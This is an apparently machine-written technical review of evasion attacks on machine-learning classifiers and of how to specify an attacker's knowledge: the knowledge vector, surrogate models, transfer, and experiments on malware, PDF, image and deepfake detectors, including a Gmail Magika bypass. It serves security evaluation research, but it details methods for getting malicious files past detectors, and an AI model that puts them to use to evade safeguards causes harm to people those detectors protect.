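# Specifying what an attacker knows about a classifier: training data, features, algorithm, parameters and defense

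## The parts of a classifier that an attacker may know

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs by the kind of object they show. An *evasion attack* changes an input so that a trained classifier in use puts it in the wrong class. For example, a spammer might misspell "cheap" so that a filter no longer recognizes the word. How well such an attack works depends on what the attacker knows about the *target*, the classifier under attack, so anyone who reports that a classifier withstands evasion has to specify the attacker's knowledge. Researchers long described attackers as either *white-box*, with full access to the target, or *black-box*, with little or no access. Many now state what the attacker knows about each part of the classifier.

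*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of attacks on classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter while leaving it readable. Interest grew sharply from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep neural networks misclassify images. *Wild Patterns* describes an attacker by her goal (what error she wants), capability (what she can change) and knowledge.

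### How a classifier is built

Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, is a useful example because its parts are easy to distinguish. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The designer starts with *training data*, a collection of apps labeled as benign or malicious. The designer then chooses *features*, the measurable properties that will represent each app to the learning program. Drebin's features are strings, such as a requested permission (to send text messages, for example), a call to a sensitive system function, or a network address in the code. Each app becomes a long row of ones and zeros, with a one for each string that is present.

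The next part is the *learning algorithm*. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and sets the weights to separate the two classes by the widest margin. Choosing the algorithm includes choosing the objective function, the quantity that training minimizes. Drebin's objective function is the sum of two penalties, one for large weights and one for training apps that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. Training produces the *parameters*, which are one weight per feature and a constant called the bias. To classify a new app, Drebin sums the bias and the weights of the features it finds, and reports malware if the total is zero or more.

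A neural network for images has the same four parts. Its features are usually the pixel values, its algorithm includes the architecture (the number and kind of layers), and it has far more parameters.

### Why gradients help the attacker

Most classifiers, like Drebin, compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Here the score is g(x), and positive values mean "malicious." The attacker starts with a malicious input x₀ and looks for the version x with the lowest possible score within a distance d_max of x₀. This limit represents the effort of making changes or the need to keep the input useful. For example, a spammer can alter only so many words before the message no longer works as an advertisement. A score just below zero would be enough to evade the classifier, but *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013)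 has the attacker lower the score as far as she can, because a designer could catch an input that barely crosses the threshold by shifting the threshold slightly.

The *gradient* of the score lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so the attacker takes a step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and steps again. If a step leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves back to its edge. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the vector of weights at every point, so an attacker who knows the weights can compute the attack. For a neural network, the gradient varies from point to point, but the attacker can compute it from the parameters using the chain rule.

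In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear support vector machine, and their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They supposed that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the low rate to the strategy, which suited linear classifiers but was too crude for this one. Gradient descent evaded nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks without much trouble, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

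Gradient descent can also get stuck in a flat region where the training data had few or no examples and the score is still positive. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that draws the attack toward regions where legitimate samples are dense. The attacker needs some legitimate samples to compute this term, so data is useful even to an attacker who already knows the parameters.

### Surrogates, transfer and queries

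An attacker without the target's parameters cannot compute its gradient, but she can train or obtain another model, called a *surrogate*, use its gradient to craft an input, and send that input to the target. An attack *transfers* when it is built on one model and also succeeds against another. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) measure transfer by the target's loss (the numerical size of its error) on an input the attacker optimized against the surrogate.

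A *query* is an input that the attacker submits to the target to see its answer, which may be a bare label or a numerical score. The attacker can use queries to search directly, changing the input a little at a time and watching the response, or to improve a surrogate. In the 2013 evasion paper, Biggio and colleagues recommend training the surrogate on the target's labels instead of the true ones whenever the attacker can get them, because the surrogate has to imitate the target, including its errors.

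In 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented an attack called "Bayes vs. Bayes," which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues mention in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). He trained a second spam filter on feedback from the filter under attack, then used the second filter to find words that would get spam past the first.

An attacker who knows a classifier completely may still use a surrogate. Decision trees and random forests have no usable gradient, so a smooth imitation of one may be easier to attack.

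### Why two labels were too coarse

Suppose a company sells a malware detector that uses a published neural network architecture and some features of the company's own. The company keeps the training samples private, but its engineers have described some of the features in public. An attacker who has read the public material knows the architecture and those features, but not the training data or the parameters. Calling her "white-box" would be wrong, and calling her "black-box" would leave out what she knows, which may be enough to train a good surrogate.

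Attackers' knowledge of real systems is even more mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Gmail's attachment scanning. Gmail first runs a fast check for known signatures. File-type detectors, including a neural network called Magika, then route each file to a specialized scanner, such as one for PDFs. Google had released Magika as open source, and the production version had exactly the same parameters at the time of the attack. Changing 13 bytes of a malware sample fooled Magika in 90% of cases, which could send the file to a scanner not built for its type.

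Nasr and colleagues call this setting "full whitebox," which is accurate for Magika but not for the whole pipeline. The attack needed no parameters of the specialized scanners, because it aimed to avoid the scanner that fitted the file. The researchers also began with only a hypothesis that Gmail ran the public version of Magika, and confirmed it by sending several samples through Gmail and comparing the behavior. Their exact knowledge of the parameters therefore depended on a little query access, which the term "whitebox" does not convey.

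The term "black-box" is no more precise. Nasr and colleagues use it for an attacker who may send queries and faces a defender who keeps a small set of secrets, while Demontis and colleagues, in their transfer paper, use it for one who knows the features but may not send queries.

Papers still use the terms "white-box" and "black-box", but they increasingly define them. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) has one attacker of each kind and specifies that the black-box attacker lacks the training data, the learning algorithm, the architecture and the weights. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the attacker knows 10% each of the benign and malicious training samples, on the ground that information about well-known malware families and benign software is semipublic. A reader could not infer these percentages from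 either term. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the attacker's knowledge as a dimension of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and slides by Vassilev for NIST divide that knowledge into white-box, gray-box and black-box.

### From a taxonomy of attacks to a list of parts

The list developed from a 2006 scheme by Barreno and colleagues, which sorted attacks along three axes but did not include what the attacker knows. The first axis is whether an attack influences training or only exploits the finished classifier. The second is whether it targets one particular input or any input that works. The third is whether it lets hostile inputs through or causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

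Later in the same paper, however, they consider whether each component can be kept secret. They assume that the learning algorithm is common knowledge, as is standard practice in security. They think hiding the features may be realistic for a system with few deployments, but they doubt that the training set can be hidden, since an attacker who knows anything about the problem knows something about the data. They also point out that the value of feedback depends on what else the attacker knows, which later lists tend to omit. An attacker with no idea what type of boundary the classifier draws might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space, but one who knows the algorithm could need only a few well-chosen probes.

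*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), the Berkeley group's next version, kept the three axes and explicitly assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, part or all of the training set. She might have obtained the data by eavesdropping on the network while the defender was collecting it. The group preferred overestimating the attacker to underestimating her.

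In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues devote a section to the attacker's knowledge, which they divide into three components: the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Designers should therefore assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. They might hope to hide specialized features, but many features are standard for their task, and an attacker can approximate unusual ones with simpler ones. The data are the most plausible of the three to keep secret, because many systems already protect user data for other reasons. Huang and colleagues also warn that assuming an attacker knows everything may be so unrealistic that it makes the evaluation needlessly pessimistic.

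Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, observed that earlier work had discussed attackers' knowledge only qualitatively, mostly as each application suggested. They proposed a systematic list of five things an attacker may know: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces, the trained decision function with its parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives. The 2013 evasion paper had already used this framework to define one attacker with perfect knowledge and one with limited knowledge. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, linked the items to the steps in designing a classifier. They also warned that a classifier may look more secure against attackers who do not know its features or algorithm,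 but that this security lasts only while those details stay secret.

The notation dates from 2017, when Demontis and colleagues, in the Drebin paper, wrote the attacker's knowledge as a vector of three parts, (D, X, f), with f including the parameters. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues made the parameters a separate part of the vector in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). They were studying poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, but the vector suits evasion equally well, and Biggio and Roli adopted it for both.

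### The knowledge vector and its four settings

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w),

where D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm together with its objective function, and w the trained parameters (and hyperparameters, the settings that the designer fixes before training). A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only an estimate of that part. They name four settings.

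| Setting | Knowledge vector | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (PK) | (D, X, f, w) | Every part of the target |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (LK-SD) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The true features and algorithm; she collects similar data and trains on them |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (LK-SL) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The true features; she substitutes both data and algorithm |
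| Zero knowledge (ZK) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | An estimate of every part |

PK is the worst case, so simulating it gives a designer a rough upper bound on the damage to expect. If the simulated attack is weak, that estimate can be too low, as the PDF detector showed. In LK-SD, the parameters have a hat but the algorithm does not, because the attacker knows the algorithm but trains it on different data, which produces different weights. LK-SL also covers an attacker who knows the algorithm but cannot optimize against it, as with the random forests above.

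The name "zero knowledge" is misleading because, as Biggio and Roli point out, every attacker knows what the classifier is for. If it tells kinds of animals apart, its designer trained it on pictures of animals, and the attacker can collect some too. She also needs some idea of which changes to the input will alter the features. For example, some malware detectors run a program and watch its behavior, so an attacker who inserts code that never executes changes the file but not the features. Images are simpler, since the features are the pixels. The ZK setting therefore includes all four letters, each with a hat.

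In the Drebin paper, Demontis and colleagues use a truly empty vector θ for two cases. In the first, the malware author changes nothing. In the second, she runs the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles apps to protect them from reverse engineering. The scrambling might get an app past Drebin, but only by luck, because nobody designed it to evade Drebin.

The four names do not cover every combination. An attacker who downloads an open-source model has its parameters but may never see its training data. Her vector is then (D̂, X, f, w), which has no name in the scheme. Other combinations make little sense because the parts depend on one another. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker with the exact data, features and algorithm can train the classifier herself and obtain w. A secret random element in training, such as the starting state, might prevent this, but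 they knew of no strong guarantee that it would, and many starting states may lead to the same decision function.

The meanings of the abbreviations have shifted. For Muñoz-González and colleagues, an LK-SL attacker has the *true* training data and lacks only the algorithm, so writing out the vector is safer than relying on the abbreviation. The hat does not indicate the quality of a surrogate, since D̂ may stand for a tenth of the real training set or for a different collection from a similar source. θ also does not include feedback, the fifth item of the 2014 list. Biggio and Roli discuss queries in the text as a way to label surrogate data or refine a surrogate, but two attackers with identical vectors may differ in whether they can send any, so a specification has to state query access separately.

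### A worked example with two features

The smallest interesting case needs two features, a and b. Let the target's score be

3a + b − 4,

with positive scores meaning "malicious." The attacker's input is (2, 1), which scores 6 + 1 − 4 = 3, and she may move it a straight-line distance of 1.

In the first case, the attacker knows the weights. The gradient of the score is (3, 1), whose length is √10, or about 3.16. She moves the input one unit against the gradient, to roughly (1.05, 0.68). The score falls by √10 to about −0.16, so the input evades the target classifier.

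Now take the weights away and let her train a surrogate on data of her own, as in LK-SD. She gets the right features and the right kind of model, but a different formula:

a + b − 1.7.

The surrogate gives her input a score of 1.3. She moves the input one unit against the surrogate's weights, (1, 1), to about (1.29, 0.29), where the surrogate's score is −0.11. She concludes that the attack has worked, but the target gives that point a score of 0.17 and still reports malware.

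A third attacker does not know that feature a exists. She can only lower b by 1, which reduces the target's score to 2.

One rule covers all three. The drop in the target's score is the distance moved times the dot product of the true weights with the surrogate's unit direction:

drop = ε · (w · ŵ) / ‖ŵ‖,

where ε is the distance, w the true weights, ŵ the surrogate's weights and ‖ŵ‖ their length. For the surrogate (1, 1) that is (3 + 1)/√2, or 2.83. An attacker who sees only b has in effect the surrogate (0, 1), and her drop is 1.

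| What the attacker works from | Drop in the target's score | Score afterward | Distance she would need to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights (3, 1) | 3.16 | −0.16 | just over 0.95 |
| Surrogate weights (1, 1) | 2.83 | 0.17 | just over 1.06 |
| Feature b alone | 1 | 2 | just over 3 |

The surrogate achieved 89% of the best possible drop, and it would have worked with about 6% more distance. Whether the missing weights matter therefore depends on the distance the tester allows. A larger distance would not help the third attacker if b is a count that cannot go below zero, because the most she can do is lower b from 1 to 0.

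The surrogate's constant, −1.7, isn't part of the rule, so it doesn't affect where the attacker moves, but it has a large effect on what she expects. If it had been −1, she would have produced exactly the same input, but the surrogate's score would have stopped at 0.59 and she would have predicted failure. Success on the surrogate is therefore a separate measurement from success on the target.

In the transfer paper, Demontis and colleagues derive a general form of the rule that uses the gradients of the two models' losses instead of the weights. The attack does the most damage when the two gradients point the same way. A surrogate achieves a fraction of that maximum equal to the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which in the example is 0.89 for (1, 1) and 0.32 for b alone. The rule is exact for a linear score, as in the example. For a curved score it is an approximation that works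 well when the changes are small or the curvature is gentle.

The rule also assumes that the attacker's change is measured by straight-line distance. If she may instead change each feature by up to 1, independently of the other, a limit often set for images, her best move depends only on the *signs* of the weights, as their analysis also shows. The surrogate has both signs right, so she lowers a and b by 1 each. The target's score falls by 4 to −1, the same result she would get if she knew the weights.

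## Setting how much of the training data the attacker has

In the worked example, the attacker without the target's weights trained a surrogate on her own data and got (1, 1) instead of (3, 1). With different data, she might have come closer or missed by much more. A specification that describes her data only as "surrogate data" leaves open where the data came from, how much she has, and whether any of it is also in the target's training set.

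### From the exact training set to no data

| What the attacker has | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact training set | Retrain the target, if she also knows the features and the algorithm; otherwise train a different model on the same examples |
| Part of the training set | Train a surrogate on fewer of the same examples |
| Fresh samples from the same distribution | Train a surrogate on different examples of the same kind |
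| Data from elsewhere | Train a surrogate for the same task or a similar one, with errors wherever the two sources differ |
| No data | Borrow a model that someone else has trained, or rely on queries |

Two sets of samples come from the same distribution if they are, in effect, random draws from one pool. If a company shuffles its email archive, trains a spam filter on one half and gives the attacker the other half, she has fresh samples from the same distribution. If she instead collects email at another company, she has data from elsewhere. Since D̂ can stand for the data in any of the middle three rows of the table, a specification should also describe the data in words.

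Fresh samples help an attacker less than the same number of original ones, because models trained on different samples from the same pool still differ. Demontis and colleagues measure this by how much a surrogate's loss varies when they redraw its training set. If it varies a lot, as it can for neural networks and decision trees, an attack that works on one surrogate may fail on the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes a 2019 proposal that may also explain why the original data helps more. It holds that vulnerability is a property of the dataset, because models learn patterns that help predict the label but break under small changes. On that view, two models with the same training data will share weaknesses even if their architectures differ. The survey adds that attacks also transfer between models trained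 on different datasets, so an attacker without the original data may still succeed.

### The surrogate-data attack of 2013

Biggio and colleagues worked out the attack for someone who has fresh samples, the limited-knowledge setting that Biggio and Roli later called LK-SD. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. She collects samples from the same distribution as the training data, for example by capturing network traffic or by gathering spam and legitimate email from another source.
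2. She labels them, either with the true labels or, if she can query the target, with the target's own answers.
3. She trains a surrogate on them. Its score is ĝ(x).
4. She starts from her malicious input x⁰ and changes it step by step to lower the surrogate's score, while keeping it close to legitimate samples.
5. She submits the result to the target.

In the fourth step she looks for the x that minimizes

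F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where the sum runs over the n legitimate samples x₁, …, xₙ that she has.

The first term, ĝ(x), is the surrogate's estimate of how malicious the input is. The kernel k is largest when x coincides with the legitimate sample xᵢ and shrinks as the two move apart. The bandwidth h sets how fast it shrinks. The sum of the kernels, divided by n, estimates how densely legitimate samples surround x. Subtracting this estimate steers the attacker toward dense regions, and λ sets how much weight density gets relative to the surrogate's score. With λ = 0, the attacker descends the surrogate's score alone. The constraint is the limit on changes from the previous section.

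The density term helps this attacker because her surrogate is least reliable where she has no samples, and a point there can score low on the surrogate but high on the target. The two models are more likely to agree near known legitimate samples, where the target's score is also more likely to be negative. However, the density term makes her path less direct, so she may need more changes to reach the same score.

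The attacker minimizes F by gradient descent, as before, and stops when F hardly changes. If the features are counts, she can't change them by a fraction, so she picks the permitted change that best matches the direction of the gradient.

### What the 2013 experiments found

Biggio and colleagues first illustrated the attack on handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s and gave the attacker perfect knowledge. The attacker could change one correctly classified 3 by a total of 5,000 gray levels, with each pixel ranging from 0 to 255. Without the density term, the image was soon classified as a 7 but looked little like one. With the term weighted at λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image resembled a mixture of the two digits. The demonstration used only one image, reported no false-negative rate and did not test an attacker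 with limited knowledge.

The main experiment used 500 malicious PDF files from a collection called Contagio and 500 benign ones from the web, randomly split five times into a training set and a test set of 500 each. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that mark the kinds of object inside a PDF. Removing an object can corrupt the file but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total.

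The PK attacker had the target classifier itself. The LK attacker had 100 surrogate samples, a fifth the size of the training set, and labeled them with the target's predictions. For the density term, both attackers used λ = 500, h = 10 and at most the 50 nearest benign files. When all 50 are used, a benign file 10 keywords away contributes 500/50 × e⁻¹, or about 3.7, and one 30 keywords away contributes about 0.5, so the nearest benign files have the most influence.

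Biggio and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of benign files, then plotted the false-negative rate, the share of malicious files that got through, against the number of added keywords. An attacker with perfect knowledge and no density term could evade the linear support vector machine almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attack mostly added the same keyword repeatedly, because a linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. A nonlinear support vector machine was somewhat harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but only because the search stalled on flat regions of the score, and adding the density term let it continue. The same term made the linear classifier harder to evade, because it diverted the attack from the most direct path.

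For the LK attacker without the density term, the false-negative rates were only slightly lower than for the PK attacker. Three details of the design helped her:

- She could send the target 100 queries. This mattered little, because the target classified almost all the files correctly and true labels gave similar results.
- She had the exact list of keywords, which the researchers had extracted from the target's training set.
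- Her samples came from the test set, which also supplied the files she was trying to disguise, so her surrogate may have trained on some of those very files.

These results are dated, and they come from a small corpus and a detector that used only keyword counts. But they show that an attacker without any of the training data could keep most of her success if she knew the detector's features and had other data from the same source.

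### Grading the data by quality and quantity

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and graded the attacker's data on two scales. *Quality* is how much the distribution of the attacker's data overlaps with that of the target's training data, in the images or in the labels. The overlap can be absent, partial or complete. *Quantity* is either sufficient or insufficient to train a useful model. They let the tester decide what counts as useful and suggest, for example, a surrogate whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the target's. An attacker with only a handful of images from the right distribution can still train a shallow surrogate, and some attacks are designed for that case.

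Pretrained models complicate the grading because an attacker who downloads one benefits from its training data even if she has no images of her own. Suya and colleagues grade the quantity of such an attacker's data as zero and base the quality grade on the pretrained model's training data. This rule is sensible because otherwise an attacker using a surrogate trained on the target's own dataset would be graded as having no knowledge of the data.

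One drawback of their scale is that "complete overlap" covers both an attacker who has the training set itself and one who has fresh samples from its distribution. They chose this because they consider distributions more fundamental than the datasets drawn from them. But the two attackers know different things, so a tester should record which one she simulated.

Most of the transfer attacks in the survey fall under complete overlap. None covers an attacker who has plentiful data with partial or no overlap, which Suya and colleagues consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice. An attacker can easily download many roughly similar images but can rarely sample from a company's private data. They also cite evidence that attacks can succeed much less often without overlap. The published success rates therefore come mainly from conditions that favor the attacker.

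Suya and colleagues also show how unequal knowledge can distort a comparison between attacks. The ODS-RGF attack uses surrogate models to guide its queries, and its inventors had reported that it beat the Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues built a stronger baseline by giving the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first crafted inputs on the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack only on those that failed to transfer.

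| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with surrogates | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF's apparent advantage had come from its extra knowledge, and the older method made better use of the same knowledge. This experiment varied access to surrogate models, not the amount of data, but a paper's comparison can mislead in the same way if its own attack gets more data than the rival attacks. Suya and colleagues recommend testing attacks designed for plentiful data with little data, testing attacks designed for little data with plentiful data, and reporting how success changes between those extremes. They found few such tests.

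### Partial data against a Bayesian model

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, took away one piece of knowledge at a time from the attacker. Their target was a small Bayesian neural network that predicts the quality of a white wine from 11 chemical measurements. A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each, so it predicts a range of outcomes with their probabilities. This one is a regression model, so the attacker tries to change the number it outputs rather than a class.

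In their scenario, a winery reports slightly false measurements so that a rating agency will overvalue its wine. The attacker aims for a market value of 3 and changes the measurements by a total distance of at most ε. The error is the gap between the value she gets and the one she wanted, so a lower error means a better attack.

| What the attacker lacks | Error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | Best result |
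| The architecture | Nearly the same as white-box |
| The four least predictive features | 0.43 |
| Two-thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The four most predictive features | 1.36 |

In this case, an attacker with the full training set did almost as well without knowing the architecture. Losing two-thirds of the data weakened her attack more than this, though less than losing the best features.

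Arce and colleagues then gave the attacker a harder goal: shifting the whole predicted distribution toward one with twice the mean and twice the spread. Only the attacker with the seven least predictive features did markedly worse than the white-box attacker. The attacker with the seven most predictive features did better than the white-box attacker when ε was small.

For an ideal attacker, less knowledge could not give a better attack. The white-box attacker faces the same limit on total change as the seven-feature attacker and could make any change that attacker makes, so her best possible attack is at least as good. The transfer rule of Demontis and colleagues gives the same ordering for classifiers. The seven-feature attacker's better result must therefore come from the search. The attack estimates its gradient from random samples and follows it across a surface with many dips, so it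 can stop well short of the best change. Ignoring four features that barely affect the prediction gives it fewer directions to search and probably less noise. This explanation is plausible but untested. A small lead could also be chance, since Arce and colleagues averaged only four runs per setting.

If an attacker with limited knowledge outperforms a white-box attacker, the white-box attack is probably too weak. One remedy is to restart the white-box search from the limited attacker's solution.

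Another experiment by Arce and colleagues suggests that data from the same source isn't always good enough. They used a linear model with two features and gave the attacker a fresh dataset from the same process, along with different prior assumptions about the parameters. Her attacks on the average prediction matched white-box attacks up to a change of about 0.3, then did clearly worse. When she tried to increase the model's uncertainty without moving the average, she failed at every budget. Because the experiment changed the data and the prior together, it can't show how much each contributed. The exact data may well matter more for the second goal, because a Bayesian model is uncertain mainly where its own training examples are sparse, and the attacker had different examples.

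### Fresh samples and data from elsewhere

Text classifiers give a cleaner test of fresh samples. *GradEscape* (2025) attacks detectors of AI-generated text. In one setting, the attacker sends no queries and trains a surrogate on 12,000 texts, about as many as the detector was trained on. Her texts come from the same distribution as the detector's training set, but the two sets share no texts. Her evasion rate came close to the white-box rate, so she lost little by not having the detector's own training examples.

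In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested attackers whose data came from a different source than the target's. They built one image dataset from Bing and another from Google for each of three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. The attacks did better whenever the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, even if one was trained on Bing images and the other on Google images. The choice of search engine thus seems to have mattered less than the architecture.

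Alecci and colleagues conclude that collecting one's own data may weaken an attack, but their separate analysis of the data source supports this only weakly. It compares attacks from Bing to Google with attacks from Google to Bing, so the attacker's data comes from a different source than the target's in both cases. The two directions gave almost the same results for cats and dogs, and somewhat different ones for men and women. The two collections may also have shared images, since both engines can return the same picture and the researchers describe removing duplicates only within each collection.

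In the experiments, class balance (the share of each class in the training data) had a clearer effect. When the target's training set was one-fifth men and four-fifths women, attacks that disguised men as women succeeded regardless of the balance of the attacker's own data, but disguising women as men was very hard. Many security datasets are just as imbalanced, so a specification should give the class proportions in both the target's and the attacker's training data.

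The attacker's own images matter even less if she starts from good pretrained models. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) builds a single perturbation that works on many images to attack CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. Its average success across eight classification tasks was 69.2% when the attacker built the perturbation from ImageNet images and 65.4% when she used images from another collection, MSCOCO. She had pretrained surrogates in both cases, so the comparison tests only the choice of images for crafting the attack, not what would happen if she had to train the surrogates on poorer data.

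### Training-set overlap in deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, isolated the effect of shared training data on a larger scale. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which decide whether a picture of a face is authentic or manipulated, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Four of the training sets each covered one kind of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth covered all four. For each detector, they altered 2,000 manipulated images to make it classify them as authentic, changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range, and then tested the altered images on the other 59.

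To measure the value of shared data, they compared pairs of detectors that were otherwise alike, leaving out those trained on all four manipulations. They attacked with AutoAttack, a standard suite, and with CW-EOT, which optimizes each image to survive small rotations, shifts and noise.

| What surrogate and target share | Gain in success, AutoAttack | Gain in success, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |
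| Pretraining | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |

A tester who ran only AutoAttack would have concluded that the training data hardly mattered. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same data rely on the same fragile cues and that CW-EOT exploits these cues better than AutoAttack does, though they did not measure this directly. They trained each detector only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

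The comparison is between an attacker who has the target's training set and one who has images of a different kind of manipulation, so it doesn't show how well an attacker with new examples of the *same* kind would do. Overlap in training data also doesn't fully explain how often attacks succeed. The detectors trained on all four kinds of manipulation were trained on every face-editing image, yet attacks between them and the face-editing detectors succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time, compared with at least 24% for the other three kinds.

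Pretraining is worth listing separately in a specification, although the knowledge vector has no separate letter for it. Half of these detectors started from a model trained on ImageNet photographs and half from a face-recognition model, and that choice mattered more than the deepfake data did. Many developers start from public pretrained models, so an attacker may be able to guess the pretraining data even when the rest of the training data is private. Shared pretraining may also have helped the attackers in the Bing and Google experiment, where Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned well-known architectures and both sides probably started from the same pretrained weights.

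Mamede and colleagues also define a "strict" attacker, whose surrogates cannot have the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated images. The sets may partly overlap, to represent a company that trains on a mixture of public and private data. They counted an image as a success if either attack, run on any permitted surrogate, got it past the target, and on average 64.48% of images succeeded. This is an upper bound, because an attacker without feedback could not know which version to submit, but keeping part of the training set private still did not make these detectors safe.

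### Giving the attacker the target's own training set

The most common mistake in specifying the attacker's knowledge of the training data is to train the surrogate on the target's own training set and then say that the attacker doesn't know it. For example, a researcher might download two ImageNet classifiers, craft attacks on one, test them on the other and call the attacker "black-box", even though both models learned from the same images. The attacker's knowledge is then (D, X, f̂, ŵ), but a reader will assume it is (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). Alecci and colleagues observe that most earlier work shared one dataset between attacker and victim, and they call this unrealistic.

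Giving the attacker the defender's training data is legitimate if the defender trained on a public dataset and the attacker could know that. But if a paper doesn't state that the data is shared, readers will think the attack works without knowledge of the training data. In the deepfake experiments, this misreading would have overstated the attacker's success by 3 to 19 percentage points, depending on the attack.

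An experiment labeled "cross-dataset" can have the same problem. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained all the surrogates and all the targets on FaceForensics++, and in their cross-dataset setting only the images under attack came from a second dataset. When the architectures matched in that setting, the surrogate for an undefended detector was the detector itself. A standard gradient attack succeeded 89.8% of the time across architectures on FaceForensics++ and 66.7% in the cross-dataset setting. They infer that attackers do not need the defender's data distribution, but the attacker always had the training data, so the experiment measures how well attacks work on unfamiliar images.

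Splitting the data before training is enough to avoid the mistake. Demontis and colleagues did this in their experiment on handwritten digits, training the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others. They did not use the target to label the surrogate's images. A specification of that attacker's data could read, "The attacker has 5,900 images with their true labels, from the same source as the target's 5,900 training images but with no overlap, and makes no queries to the target."

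## Setting which features the attacker can see and change

An attacker who has collected samples still has to turn each one into features before she can train a surrogate. In the knowledge vector, X stands for what she knows about the target's features, but the vector has no letter for what she can do to them. A specification has to answer three separate questions:

- Which features does the attacker know the target uses?
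- Which of their values can she read for a given input?
- Which can she change, and in which direction?

Suppose a spam filter uses the number of links in a message, the age of the sender's domain and the number of complaints against the sender, and a spammer has read a description of all three features. She can count the links and look up the age of her domain, but only the mail provider knows how many people have complained. She can add or remove links, but she can't make her domain older or withdraw a complaint. The features an attacker can change are her *leverage*, so this spammer has leverage only over the number of links.

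Knowing about a feature can help an attacker even if she can't change it. For example, if her domain is new, she can use a surrogate model that includes domain age to work out how many links she has to remove to compensate. She can also change features she doesn't know about, because one edit to a file often affects many features.

Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, express leverage as limits on each feature. If x is the feature vector of the original file and x′ that of the altered one, the attacker must satisfy

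x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub and ‖x′ − x‖₁ ≤ k.

x_lb and x_ub hold the lowest and highest permitted value of every feature, and k caps the sum of all the changes. For a feature the attacker can't change, both limits equal its current value. Their target classifier used counts of a Flash file's parts, such as frames and sounds, and of its uses of 4,724 built-in classes and functions. As in the PDF experiment of 2013, the attacker could add content but not remove it, so x_lb was set equal to x.

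### What the attackers of PDFrate knew

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, answered all three questions for PDFrate, a real online service that scored PDF files for signs of malware. Its designers, Smutz and Stavrou, had described it in 2012. PDFrate ran text-search patterns over a file's raw bytes instead of interpreting the file as a PDF reader would. It computed 202 features, including the number of fonts, the length of the author's name, the file size and the positions of certain keywords. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then classified the file, and the score was the percentage of trees that classified it as malicious.

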